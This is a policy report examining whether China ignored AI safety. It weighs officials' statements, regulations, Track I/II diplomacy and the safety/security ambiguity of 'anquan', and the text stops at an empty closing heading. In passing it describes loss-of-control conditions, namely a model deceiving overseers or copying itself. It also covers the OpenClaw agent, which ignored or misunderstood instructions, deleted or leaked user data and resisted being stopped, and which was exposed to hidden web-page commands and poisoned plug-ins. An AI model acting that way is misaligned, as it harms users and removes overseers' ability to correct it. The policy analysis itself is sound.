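# Did China ignore AI safety? Western expectations compared with the record

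## What exactly was China expected to do?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These models can write, program, analyse data and plan across many subjects, whereas older AI systems did one job, such as ranking search results or playing chess. The United States and China drive most of the development, as The Straits Times noted in *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Since 2023, many Western politicians, executives and commentators have assumed that China would dismiss the danger that such models might cause a catastrophe. This assumption bears on whether Western countries should regulate their own AI companies or slow them down, and whether talking to Beijing is worthwhile.

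Catastrophic risk is the risk that AI causes mass casualties or comparable damage to society. One source of this risk is misuse, such as someone using a model to help attack a power grid or build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) says that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

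The other route is loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system. Bengio and colleagues describe three conditions that would have to coincide. The system would need certain abilities, such as deceiving its overseers or copying itself to new computers. It would need a tendency to use them against people's intentions, either because somebody instructed it to or because training had given it a goal that nobody wanted. It would also need an opportunity, such as access to cloud computing or permission to run code and move money. How likely this is, and how soon it could happen, remains uncertain. A government can therefore take misuse seriously and still doubt that loss of control will ever happen, so when it says it cares about AI safety, it may mean only misuse while listeners assume it means both.

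### Why China's attitude matters elsewhere

Both dangers cross borders. Chinese companies have released many of their best models with open weights, so anyone can download, run and alter the trained parameters, while American companies keep even their older models closed, as Tech Policy Press observed in *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models*. If a Chinese laboratory releases an open-weight model without a safeguard, users in other countries get it without that safeguard too.

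Competition is the larger reason. If an American official believes that China will race ahead whatever happens, a safety rule at home looks like lost time, because someone else will build the dangerous system anyway. That argument is much weaker if China takes precautions for its own reasons. And if China would practise reciprocity, matching another party's restraint on condition that the other party keeps to it, then American restraint could lead to Chinese restraint. People in Beijing can make the same argument about Washington. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) warns that governments that fear American AI might develop and deploy their own more recklessly to keep pace. Wrongly believing that the other side doesn't care about safety can therefore help to make it careless.

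### Five claims in one

In May 2024 Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organisation that works on AI safety, described the assumption on a podcast, Carnegie Council's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024). Some influential people, Ng said, held that China was indifferent to the dangers of AI, or would probably do nothing about them. Not caring and not acting are different charges, and "China" lumps together officials, scientists, regulators and companies. Pulled apart, the assumption contains at least five claims:

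1. Chinese officials would refuse to acknowledge the risk or to join talks about it.
2. China's leading scientists would not share the concern.
3. The Chinese state would not write severe risks into its rules.
4. Chinese developers would do no serious safety work.
5. China would accept no costly restraint even if others did.

China could meet any one of these expectations without meeting the others. An official can warn about runaway AI in the same week that a company releases a model without testing it for weapons knowledge, and scientists can sign warnings that no regulator reads.

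Claim 4 depends on what "serious" means, and the fair comparison is with developers elsewhere, whose record is uneven. In 2024, AI companies from several countries made safety commitments at a summit in Seoul. A year later, AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* described compliance around the world as patchy and found that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled their commitments. Claim 5 is about what China would do if others held back, which nobody can observe directly while others have held back only a little.

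Claim 5 could also turn out to be right even if China is not careless. Matt Sheehan, a researcher on Chinese AI policy, argues in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* that the most important measures for now will be domestic ones in both countries. He thinks a "we do X because you've promised to do it too" bargain is unlikely. A country may restrain its own companies because it fears an accident at home, and still refuse to make that restraint part of a deal with another country.

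The expectation that China would ignore AI safety is easily confused with a milder view. CNA reported in *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) that Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable. AI Frontiers judged in 2025 that Chinese policy put development and growth ahead of safety at the frontier. Either view may well be right, but making safety a second priority is different from ignoring it. Defenders of the original expectation should not switch to the milder view after the fact. A handful of speeches is also not enough to prove their critics right.

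### What counts as evidence

A government can make a promise whether or not it means to keep it, so others learn little from the promise alone. Kai Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2021) describes the standard remedy in the study of international relations, which is for a sincere party to do something so burdensome that an insincere one would probably not do it. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, applies the idea to AI and defines costly signals as statements or actions that would bring the sender political, reputational or monetary losses if it backed down.

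On that reasoning, evidence about China's attitude comes in four grades. The weakest is speeches, declarations and pledges without a penalty, such as a prime minister's promise to a climate summit that emissions will fall. Institutions are stronger evidence because somebody has to set them up and keep them going, as with the hotline the United States established with Moscow after the Cuban Missile Crisis. Binding rules are stronger still because they penalise disobedience, as a speed limit does. The strongest evidence is action that involves sacrifice or risk. A state that mobilises its troops in a crisis spends money and takes risks, so other governments draw conclusions about its resolve that they could not draw from a communiqué.

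The ladder is rough, because breaking a promise can have consequences. CSET counts public commitments among the costly signals, under the name "tying hands", because a leader who breaks them loses face at home and abroad. Patell and Guest doubt that this goes far enough when the prize is very large. An aggressive state could feign restraint until it has the decisive technology and then break its word, because the embarrassment would be trivial beside the gain. Intentions can also change, either because a new leader takes over or because the same leader wants new things once overwhelming power is within reach. Patell and Guest are writing about how the United States might reassure its rivals, but their reasoning applies to other states too.

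Even evidence in the upper grades may not show concern about catastrophic risk. A strict rule can address something else entirely, and a government can make a real sacrifice for unrelated reasons. This report therefore assesses each item of evidence by what the government gave up and whether anyone intended the measure to reduce catastrophic risk.

The evidence needed also depends on the claim. Claim 1 is about speaking and attending, so statements and attendance can refute it outright. Statements are also the natural evidence for judging claim 2, although the Communist Party's goals for AI seriously constrain individual scientists and companies, as China Media Project argued in *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025). Only the text of rules can decide claim 3. The best evidence for judging claim 4 is tests that developers have run and releases they have changed or delayed as a result. Speeches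 cannot refute claim 5, however many there are.

### Who decides in China

The broad order of this system is clear enough, but outsiders see only part of it. Sheehan warns that turf wars inside the bureaucracy are very hard to interpret from abroad, and he calls some of the analysis informed speculation.

Real power lies with the Party, which works through reporting lines and Party committees inside state bodies. Xi Jinping and the Politburo, the Party's top leadership, steer policy partly through commissions for fields such as cyberspace and science. They can overrule anyone below them but rarely write technical requirements, so a ministry still has to turn a concern voiced at the top into something a company must do. The State Council, China's cabinet, issues the big national programmes, including the 2017 plan for AI development and the 2025 "AI Plus" initiative to spread AI through the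 economy. These programmes set tasks for ministries and local governments but do not usually specify which tests developers must run.

That job falls mainly to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main regulator of online content and AI services. The CAC is also the office of a Party commission chaired by Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, which puts it close to the top leadership. It has led the drafting and enforcement of China's binding AI rules and can make companies register and test models before launch. According to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, providers whose services could sway public opinion must carry out a security assessment and file their language models with the CAC. This requirement does not cover models that a company uses only in-house. For years the CAC focused mainly on politically unwelcome content. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) found that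 information control was a central goal of all three of China's most important early AI regulations. According to Sheehan, the CAC and the bodies under it have since also turned to other risks, including cyberattacks and loss of control.

Other ministries also handle parts of AI policy. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency, coordinates AI policy across government, though Beijing has never made that role public and Sheehan cannot tell how well the coordination works. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology handles industrial uses and often issues rules jointly with other agencies. In April 2026, the ministry and nine others published measures on ethics review of AI research, as Geopolitechs reported in *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026).

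The latest proposal from the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM), which controls China's exports, shows how hard it can be to judge a policy's purpose. On 16 October 2026, MOFCOM and the science ministry published a draft list of 40 technologies whose export they would ban or restrict, 23 of them in AI. *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (Chan, 2026) reported that models with two trillion or more parameters could need permission to go abroad. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas but exempts access through an API, the interface through which a customer's software sends requests to a model. MOFCOM named "ensuring that AI remains under human control" among its aims. But the list also includes solar panel manufacturing and chip design, where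 nobody fears losing control of the technology, and rivalry with the United States would explain most of the list. If Beijing adopts the draft, it will impose costs on Chinese companies but will still be weak evidence of restraint motivated by catastrophic risk.

The standards bodies rank below the ministries. TC260, the national committee that writes cybersecurity and AI safety standards, works under the CAC and publishes the country's AI Safety Governance Framework, whose third version came out in September 2026. (The Chinese word translated as "safety" in that title, *anquan*, also means "security".) Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that the CAC is in no hurry to issue new binding law and uses TC260's updates to maintain its influence. Such a framework isn't binding on its own, but it gains force when a regulator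 builds its contents into a mandatory test. CAICT, a research academy under the industry ministry, is in a similar position. It invites companies to register for its safety evaluations, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*.

State-backed laboratories such as Shanghai AI Laboratory can test models, publish their findings and advise officials, but they cannot give companies orders. Several belong to the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), China's counterpart to other countries' national AI safety institutes. In 2025 AI Frontiers found that CnAISDA had eminent leaders but no dedicated staff or budget, so its existence alone does not merit full credit.

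Private companies train most of China's well-known models. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI choose what to build, how much to spend on safety and whether to publish the weights, for as long as the state lets them. In December 2024, The Diplomat described Beijing's approach as more hands-off than one would expect, but recalled that regulators had stopped the stock market listing of Jack Ma's Ant Group and forced the company to restructure. ETO's *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (2026) lists a later intervention, in April 2026, when the government blocked Meta's purchase of the Chinese-founded AI agent developer Manus and ordered the parties to undo the deal. Companies can lobby and delay, but they cannot openly refuse, so where Chinese developers have no duty to test for catastrophic risks, Beijing has the power to impose one and has not used it.

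### Who is in the room

Diplomats sort international talks by who takes part. Track I is between governments, Track 1.5 brings officials and private experts together, and Track II involves only private experts. USIP's *A Primer on Multi-track Diplomacy* notes that people often call the last two "back channel" diplomacy. Unofficial talks can lead to formal agreements. The 1993 Oslo Accords between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization grew out of Track II discussions, according to NTI, an American organisation that works on nuclear risks. But private experts cannot commit a state, so a joint statement by Chinese and Western professors is good evidence on claim 2 and only indirect evidence on claim 1.

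The American and Chinese governments held a Track I meeting on AI in 2024. The foreign ministry led the Chinese side, which also included the CAC, the NDRC, the science and industry ministries and the Party's foreign affairs commission. Even such a broad delegation leaves some doubt about who could carry out an agreement. In Sheehan's experience, the Chinese officials best placed to engage with Americans often have little real power, while those with power often lack both the experience and the desire to talk to foreigners.

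## Where did the expectation come from?

American worry about Chinese AI took shape in 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in the field by 2030. Technology companies soon used that worry to argue against regulation. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026) recounts that Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's founder, told the Senate in 2018 that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. By 2021 Eric Schmidt, a former Google chief executive, was claiming that "China is not busy stopping things because of regulation", a line that Toner, Xiao and Ding quoted in *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess* (2023).

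Schmidt's line was about regulation in general, but it resembles claim 3, that the Chinese state would not write severe risks into its rules. People extended the argument to catastrophic risk in 2023, when prominent figures began asking AI companies to stop.

### What people said about China

In March 2023 Elon Musk, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and many others signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in the development of advanced AI. Schmidt opposed the pause because it would "simply benefit China", Fortune (2023) reported, although he wanted everyone to meet quickly and discuss guardrails. He assumed that Chinese companies would carry on while American ones stopped. This is a mild version of claim 5, that China would refuse any restraint that required a sacrifice even if others accepted it, because Schmidt did not say how Beijing would respond if asked to pause too. It is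 also much weaker than saying that China did not care about safety, since a government can fear the technology and still fear falling behind more.

Senators discussed a pause in AI development on 19 April 2023, at the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Hearing to Receive Testimony on the State of Artificial Intelligence*. Senator Mike Rounds saw the greater risk in "taking a pause while our competitors leap ahead of us", according to TechTarget, which again assumes claim 5. Jason Matheny, the head of the RAND Corporation, objected instead that it would be very hard to broker an international pause that anyone could verify, Gizmodo reported. That objection would apply even if Beijing feared AI. Shyam Sankar of the data analytics company Palantir feared that a pause would let China set the world's standards, and he mentioned restrictions that Chinese regulators had recently announced for AI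 models. He was worried about Chinese rules spreading, so he was hardly asserting claim 3. In Fox News's coverage, the message of the hearing was that a halt would only give China more power.

In May, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told another Senate hearing that regulation might slow American industry so much that "China or somebody else makes faster progress". This remark was about speed and included none of the five claims.

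The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen was far blunter. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), he called Chinese dominance the greatest risk of AI and wrote that China views the technology as "a mechanism for authoritarian population control, full stop". Yet he made none of the five claims either. His passage on China does not mention how Beijing regards catastrophic risk. He thought it a "category error" to suppose that AI might decide to kill people, so in his view China would have been right to ignore that danger.

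Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued more carefully in *Situational Awareness*, a widely read essay series of 2024. In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail* he called an international safety treaty "fanciful". He reasoned that governments worried enough about superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) to take its safety risks seriously would also see that a few months' lead could decide who dominates the world. This is claim 5, and it does not depend on claim 1, that Chinese officials would refuse to acknowledge the risk. In Aschenbrenner's scenario they understand the risk and race anyway. He admitted that he did not know the Party's intentions. He also thought a deal would become possible once the United States was clearly winning, because China would have no better option.

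American officials took up the theme in 2025. Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office, and David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, complained that the order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same", as Transformer reported. Sacks only hinted at claim 3, and China had by then regulated generative AI for two years. Julian Gewirtz, who had been senior director for China on Biden's National Security Council, recalled in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* (2026) that JD Vance, the vice-president, and other senior officials had openly mocked AI safety as an idea. Their mockery was not a claim about China, and a government that ridicules AI safety is badly placed to accuse another of neglecting it.

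Writers in less prominent places, including online forums for people who feared AI, said outright that China did not care. *AI Safety in China*, a forum post of May 2023, called the field there "almost nonexistent" and guessed that 10 to 20 people in China had jobs in it, most of them expatriates. That is close to claims 2 and 4, about scientists and developers. Others on those forums held that neither China's leaders nor the researchers who advised them had any real concern, which adds claim 1.

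### Reasons for believing it

Much of the case rested on the 2017 plan. But a state that wants to lead in a technology may also regulate it, and the plan itself set targets for AI laws, ethical norms and security assessment. In 2025 Carnegie Endowment researchers divided Chinese AI policy since the plan into four eras. The first, of minimal regulation and massive investment, lasted until early 2020. Beijing then cracked down on technology companies until late 2022, and after that loosened its approach because it wanted growth. The researchers called the unsettled period that began in early 2025 the "Crossroads Era". Anyone who relied on the plan in 2023 to explain how China governed AI was describing the first era. But the loosening after 2022 does suggest that readers of the plan had understood Beijing's priorities, since Beijing relaxed regulation when the economy weakened.

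It is also unclear whether China wanted to win the race Americans had in mind, which was to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually meaning AI that matches people at most mental work. Transformer points out that the AI Plus initiative does not mention AGI, that the NDRC has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity, and that the government has not pooled the country's computing power in one large project. This counts against the view that China was racing recklessly. It also gives the sceptics some support, because officials who do not expect AI to rival people have less reason to fear losing control of it.

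The small size of the safety community was better evidence, though the forum post's author acknowledged that the estimate was a guess. The author looked for people who resembled the Western field and found mostly expatriates from effective altruism, a charitable movement that has funded much work on AI risk. The author considered the movement's name toxic in China. Such a count would miss Chinese scientists who had similar worries but used other labels. Two of them, Huang Tiejun and Gao Wen, sat on a committee that advises the government on AI and had published an article on the dangers of AGI in 2021. Much of the discussion was also in Chinese. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, translates Chinese writing on AI in a weekly newsletter, partly to correct American misconceptions, as Ding discussed in *What We Get Wrong About AI & China*. When CnAISDA appeared in 2025, Carnegie Endowment researchers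 called it a victory for Chinese "policy entrepreneurs" who had long warned of catastrophe. Still, the guess may have been close to the number of people working on the problem full time.

Many people also assumed that an authoritarian government would ignore dangers of this kind. Fortune (2023) reported Andreessen as saying that the first priority of China's leaders is always that the population "stay under control". But a Party that values control so highly has an obvious reason to dislike machines that might escape it. Gewirtz told ChinaTalk that he could think of no regime more inclined to plan for catastrophic worst cases than the Party under Xi. The Party does not fear every risk equally, though. In the same conversation, Sheehan offered what he called a "half-baked take", that Chinese officials worry less than Americans about terrorists using AI to make CBRN weapons because they do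 not feel besieged by foreign terrorists. Gewirtz disagreed with the explanation but accepted that the concern was weaker. He attributed this to Chinese assumptions about how AI differs from existing capabilities, which he said might be changing.

Race logic can be applied without any information about China. Suppose that each of two governments would most like to be the only one racing and would least like to be the only one holding back. Each then does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race even if both would prefer that neither did. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Aschenbrenner also argued that a treaty would not help. Arms control could hold in the 1980s, he wrote, because each superpower kept thousands of nuclear weapons and would have gained little by cheating, but cheating on an AI treaty could bring a decisive advantage if a lead of a few months is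 enough.

But this conclusion depends on how the governments rank the outcomes. If Beijing fears a runaway system more than second place, it would rather both sides held back than win the race, and holding back can be in its interest as long as each side trusts the other to do the same. Predicting from race logic that China will not hold back assumes that it fears second place more. Nobody who applied the same logic to Washington would conclude that Americans don't care about safety.

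The argument was also useful to people who wanted no regulation. In the remarks that Fortune reported, Andreessen said that once someone brings up China, Washington starts saying that American AI needs to succeed. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America called it "an open secret in DC" that attaching the word China to anything gets it done. In 2024 Andreessen's firm paid for a website against SB 1047, a California bill that would have made companies test powerful models for safety before release. The site warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The following year the firm and Greg Brockman of OpenAI launched an election fund, which raised more than $100 million and opposes policies that would help China gain AI superiority. Transformer, which collected these cases, also reports that Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan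 Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later decided that this was a sales pitch.

The argument could be true even though it suited lobbyists, and not everyone who used it opposed regulation. Aschenbrenner and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, feared both China and the technology, and concluded that America needed a longer lead. Transformer also has a stake, since it discloses that its main funder is a foundation concerned with catastrophic risk. But the lobbying does explain why the argument spread so widely without anyone checking the part about China. People campaigning against a safety bill need voters to believe that it would help a rival, and they don't need the details of that rival's own rules to do this.

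### What outsiders could see in 2023

Anyone looking for Chinese concern about catastrophe at that time would have found little. The best evidence for claim 1 comes from Gewirtz, who told ChinaTalk that Beijing at first gave Biden's officials "the cold shoulder" when they pushed to get AI safety onto the agenda for the two presidents. Chinese officials were unhappy about American export controls and the wider competition over AI. They agreed after realising that the world expected the two most powerful countries to lead on AI safety and that they would give up little by discussing it. Gewirtz worked for one side of that negotiation, but his account doesn't flatter either side. It means that claim 1 was a fair description of Beijing's behaviour for a while. It is weaker evidence that Beijing was indifferent, because the reasons he gives for the refusal are grievances about trade and rivalry,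 and he does not report that anyone in Beijing called the danger imaginary. His reasons for the later acceptance are not very reassuring, since Beijing gave up so little by joining.

China's regulations then dealt mainly with content, so they would not have changed Western expectations. Sheehan describes Beijing's approach to new technology as "control, harness, govern". Beijing first secures its hold over speech, then spreads the technology through the economy, and only then deals with wider effects. For AI, he dates the first phase from 2021 to 2023, the same years in which Western opinion on the subject was forming. He judged even the first version of TC260's safety framework, in 2024, "very light" on what Americans would call AI safety. The 2025 version covered misuse and loss of control at greater length. When he asked people involved what that meant, they told him that the subject was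 now on the agenda but that they did not yet know what they thought about it.

Claim 4 was the best supported, and it still has some support. Sheehan said in 2026 that Chinese laboratories' testing for frontier risks was "nowhere near the level" of testing in American ones. He attributes this mostly to regulation and little to attitudes. Chinese companies already have so much compulsory compliance work that they do not add voluntary tests, whereas American companies faced few obligations and had the capacity to do more.

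### The early dissenters

Toner, Xiao and Ding argued in *Foreign Affairs* in June 2023, a few weeks after Altman's testimony, that fear of China was no reason to leave American AI unregulated, partly because China lagged. Chinese researchers had told them that China's language models were at least two or three years behind. WuDao 2.0, a Chinese model, had drawn admiring reports because it had ten times as many parameters as OpenAI's GPT-3, but it combined several models, which inflated the count. Baidu showed only prerecorded examples when it launched its chatbot, Ernie Bot. Among the Chinese models whose chips Toner, Xiao and Ding could identify, 17 used American Nvidia processors and three used Chinese ones. They compared the alarm about China to the "missile gap" of the Cold War, a Soviet lead that turned out not to exist.

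The other half of the argument was that Chinese developers worked under far tighter rules than American ones. Regulations in force since January 2023 required providers to "dispel rumors" spread with their products, and draft rules from that April would have made developers verify the accuracy of their training data. One Chinese chief executive joked to Xiao that language models there aren't even allowed to count to ten, because eight and nine together recall 1989, the year of the Tiananmen Square protests. Toner, Xiao and Ding concluded that, if anything, the United States most risked falling behind on regulation.

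This was a good answer to Schmidt's 2021 remark, but it did not address catastrophic risk, because a chatbot that cannot mention Tiananmen may still explain how to grow a pathogen. The argument that China was behind also grew weaker over time. By 2026 Jordan Schneider, the host of ChinaTalk, was discussing a gap of about nine months. And if a country trails because it lacks chips, its lag is not evidence that it is willing to hold back.

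A month after the *Foreign Affairs* article, Sheehan made the regulatory case at greater length in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023), which presented Beijing as a leader in the field from whom other regulators could learn. Later that year, Concordia AI challenged the expectation on catastrophic risk directly in its first report on AI safety in China. Its summary, *New report on the state of AI safety in China*, acknowledged that Chinese standards dealt mostly with security and robustness. It also reported that the country's top AI standards body had mentioned alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals people intend, in a 2023 document, and that the government had shown interest in keeping AI under human control. A mention in a standards document is thin evidence, but most people who said that China did not care had not looked for even that much.

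### Tse names the assumption

Brian Tse, the founder of Concordia AI, attacked the expectation in *Time* on 13 August 2025. His article, *China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S.* (Tse, 2025), opened with the sentence "China doesn't care about AI safety—so why should we?" He called this logic flawed and argued that it pervaded American policy and technology circles and gave cover for a race to the bottom.

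Tse's evidence varies in strength. That January, Ding Xuexiang, a senior Chinese official responsible for technology, had told the Davos meeting that nobody can accelerate with confidence unless the brakes work, and in April Xi had warned the Politburo of "unprecedented" risks. These are only speeches, but they count against claim 1. Tse also reported that regulators had recently removed more than 3,500 non-compliant AI products from the market. Removal is a real penalty, but a product can break Chinese rules without threatening mass casualties. The number of Chinese technical papers on frontier safety had more than doubled in a year, which is more relevant to claim 2.

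The milder argument, that American restraint would let China take the lead, was certainly as common as Tse said the assumption was. Schmidt, Rounds and Altman all used it within two months of the pause letter, and the Center for Humane Technology's podcast *The AI Race* introduced "What about China?" as the objection its hosts often heard to any regulation. People have continued to make the argument since the Biden administration ended. In September 2026 a column in Jewish World Review observed that people often view China itself as the AI safety threat. The same month, China's foreign ministry dismissed American proposals for a slowdown as "fearmongering" (Lee, 2026, *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*), which gave some new support to claim 5.

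It is harder to find named politicians and executives saying outright that China is indifferent to AI safety. Tse attributed his opening sentence to circles rather than to a person, and Ng, who had described the same belief a year earlier, also works for Concordia AI, whose business is to show that China takes the subject seriously. "Pervades" is therefore probably too strong if it means that people often stated the belief, but it may be about right if it means that they relied on it. Someone who hears that an American pause would only benefit China has to supply a reason why China would not pause as well, and the easiest is that China does not care about safety.

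## Does "anquan" mean safety or security?

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both safety and security, which makes it harder to tell whether Chinese officials care about AI safety. A translators' note to CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026), an English version of a Chinese national standard, draws the usual English distinction between safety, which means preventing accidents and unforeseen problems, and security, which means preventing deliberate abuse or sabotage. In official Chinese, *anquan* also covers keeping forbidden content away from the public and keeping the Communist Party in power. An official who promises AI *anquan* may therefore mean that the system won't malfunction, won't be hacked, won't produce banned content or won't weaken Party rule.

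### How translators choose

The Chinese drafters gave that standard an English title containing "security". CSET's translators changed the word to "safety" because they thought the standard was mainly about accidents. The translators still used "security" in places, such as the heading of a clause that requires providers to separate the system that trains a model from the one that serves users, so that data does not leak.

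Neither "safety" nor "security" fits the first hazards on the standard's list of 31 risks, which begins with incitement to subvert state power and overthrow the socialist system. A chatbot writing a pamphlet against the Party at a user's request is neither an accident nor sabotage. The list also covers discrimination, copyright and trade secrets, which English speakers would usually put under other headings.

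Other translators have chosen differently. DigiChina's *Key Chinese Think Tank's "AI Security White Paper" (Excerpts)* (2019) used "security" even in a passage that moves from Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics to Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, whose worries about AI most English speakers would call safety concerns. Jeffrey Ding writes "safety/security" in ChinAI, which is accurate but leaves the choice to the reader. One CAICT report that Ding translated this way covers prompts that get around a model's safeguards, criminal chatbots on the code-sharing site GitHub, and a news platform that blocked more than 930,000 pieces of low-quality AI content. It also lists "value alignment lapses" among the unknown risks of more capable models. Readers could get very different ideas of CAICT's worries depending on which of these items they saw.

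### The doctrine behind the word

The word is so broad partly because Xi Jinping broadened it. In April 2014 he proposed what official translations call the Overall National Security Outlook and many English-speaking writers call "comprehensive national security". Ten years later Chen Yixin, who as minister of state security oversees China's intelligence service and secret police, explained the doctrine in the Party's main theoretical journal. In *Fully Implement the Overall National Security Outlook*, he gave the highest priority to political security, by which he meant the security of state power, the political system and ideology. But he also told officials to "bring all risks that may affect national security into view", and he named AI among the newer ones, alongside biology and data. An official who fears runaway AI can therefore legitimately treat it as a national security risk, though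 one that ranks below threats to the Party's hold on power.

Chen also called development and security (*anquan*) "two wings of the same body", and in 2020 the Party wrote the pairing into the guiding principles for its next five-year plan. Chinese AI policy usually pairs them too, so calls for *anquan* tend to come with calls for faster development. The pairing doesn't show which would take priority in a conflict. Nor does the order of the two words. In the names the Carnegie Endowment gives for CnAISDA, safety comes before development in English, but development comes before *anquan* in Chinese. Development-then-*anquan* is a set phrase in Chinese, so the difference is weak evidence of either real priorities or a show for foreigners.

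In September 2026 Chen published an article about AI in the CAC's journal. Its title, as translated in *China's spy chief names two US AI models as a cyber threat* (Stan, 2026), calls for both a security barrier and "healthy and orderly development", which are the two wings again. Chen listed six risks, summarised in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026). The first was that "hostile forces" would use generative AI to fabricate political rumours and stir up confrontation. The second was cyberattack, for which he named two American models, Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber, though he did not accuse anyone of using them against China. The rest were espionage and data leaks, American technology controls, algorithmic decisions in government, and the military uses of AI. Martin's summary of the list does not include AI escaping its operators' control.

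A day later the CAC released the third version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which is partly about risks from AI systems themselves and names loss of control as a core risk. The agency's text from the previous day was also about AI *anquan*, but it dealt mostly with threats from enemies.

### "Safe, reliable, controllable"

Official texts often include a call for AI that is *anquan, kekao, kekong* (安全、可靠、可控), meaning safe (or secure), reliable and controllable. This can be a demand for political control, in which case AI is *anquan* if it does not endanger the Party, reliable if its answers keep to the official line, and controllable if the state can direct the companies that make it.

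An engineer reading the same words would instead take *anquan* to mean that AI does not cause accidents, "reliable" to mean that it performs as expected in unfamiliar conditions, and "controllable" to mean that its operators can correct it or switch it off. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies writes in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* that "controllable" can also refer to cybersecurity or to a preference for domestic technology.

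A system can satisfy the political reading but not the engineering one, or vice versa. If a model refuses every question about the Tiananmen Square protests but conceals its errors from the people who run it, it satisfies only the political reading. A foreign model that discusses Tiananmen freely and stops whenever its user tells it to satisfies only the engineering reading. An official can also mean both at once, since the state cannot use a company to direct a system that the company cannot control. Counting how often the formula appears therefore reveals almost nothing about concern over catastrophic risk.

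### Three questions for any Chinese text

A reader can learn more by asking which hazard a text names, who would be harmed, and what measure it prescribes. The measure is often the most revealing because it specifies what someone must do. Under the generative AI standard, for instance, providers assess their services using a library of at least 10,000 keywords, which they update every week. A keyword filter can keep a chatbot off banned subjects, but it can't make an agent obey its operator. If a text instead prescribes tests for deception or a way to shut a system down, it is probably about danger from the AI system itself.

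The official warnings about OpenClaw in early 2026 are a good test case. OpenClaw is an open-source AI agent, a program that does things on a user's computer, such as editing files and controlling the browser. Its icon is a lobster, so Chinese users speak of "raising lobsters". *Preventing Safety Hazards in Utilizing Open-source AI Agent* (Science and Technology Daily, 2026) reports that cities including Hefei and Shenzhen issued policies to support the craze. Meanwhile, several national agencies warned about it.

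The industry ministry's vulnerability database issued the first warning, about flawed software, on 5 February. It flagged "relatively high security risks" in certain versions, according to Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China. An account affiliated with the state secrets administration then urged government agencies to be extremely cautious, Global Times reported. The likely victim in that case was the state.

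In March CNCERT, the national team for cybersecurity emergencies, issued an alert about the AI agent OpenClaw that mixed different kinds of hazard. TechNode's *China cyber emergency center flags security risks in AI agent OpenClaw* (2026) lists leaked credentials and malicious plug-ins, which involve an attacker, alongside the accidental deletion of data. Shanghai Jian Qiao University's notice on the *anquan* use of the software, *关于OpenClaw智能体软件的安全使用提示*, explains that such accidents can happen when the agent ignores or misunderstands an instruction and then deletes emails, business data or passwords, or sends them to outsiders. The notice lists this hazard between two kinds of attack, hidden commands in web pages and poisoned plug-ins, and doesn't mark it as a different category.

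CNCERT's remedy did not depend on the difference between safety and security either. According to China Services Info's *Guidelines released to curb OpenClaw security risks*, CNCERT and an industry association later advised individuals to install OpenClaw only on dedicated devices. A dedicated device limits the damage whether a hacker takes over the agent or the agent makes a mistake on its own.

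The Ministry of State Security followed CNCERT's alert with a "safe lobster farming manual" (安全养殖手册), a phrase that drew more than a million views on the social network RedNote. Few translators would render 安全 as "secure" here. Although a state security agency published it, MLex's *China warns users of risks from 'OpenClaw' AI agent, urges tighter controls* describes a user safety manual about cybersecurity and data risks, in which the people at risk are ordinary users. According to AI Safety in China, the manual also warned that OpenClaw could spread misinformation. That hazard is harder to classify because it covers both false medical advice, which would harm the people who believed it, and political rumours, which Chen later put first among the dangers of AI.

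Of the officials, Liu Liehong, the head of the National Data Administration, came closest to what Western researchers mean by safety. He said that a well-built agent should be "an honest risk communicator", which is a requirement for how the agent behaves. Fudan University described an incident that shows why this matters. A user could not stop OpenClaw from her phone and "had to rush to my computer like a bomb disposal expert". The agent may have lost her original instruction while compressing a large volume of email.

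This was loss of control on a very small scale. The warnings are decent evidence that Chinese agencies notice when agents misbehave and call the problem *anquan*. But the harms they describe are stolen passwords, leaked secrets and deleted files. These are far less serious than mass casualties, so the OpenClaw episode is weak evidence in an argument about catastrophic risk.

### The China Media Project's objection

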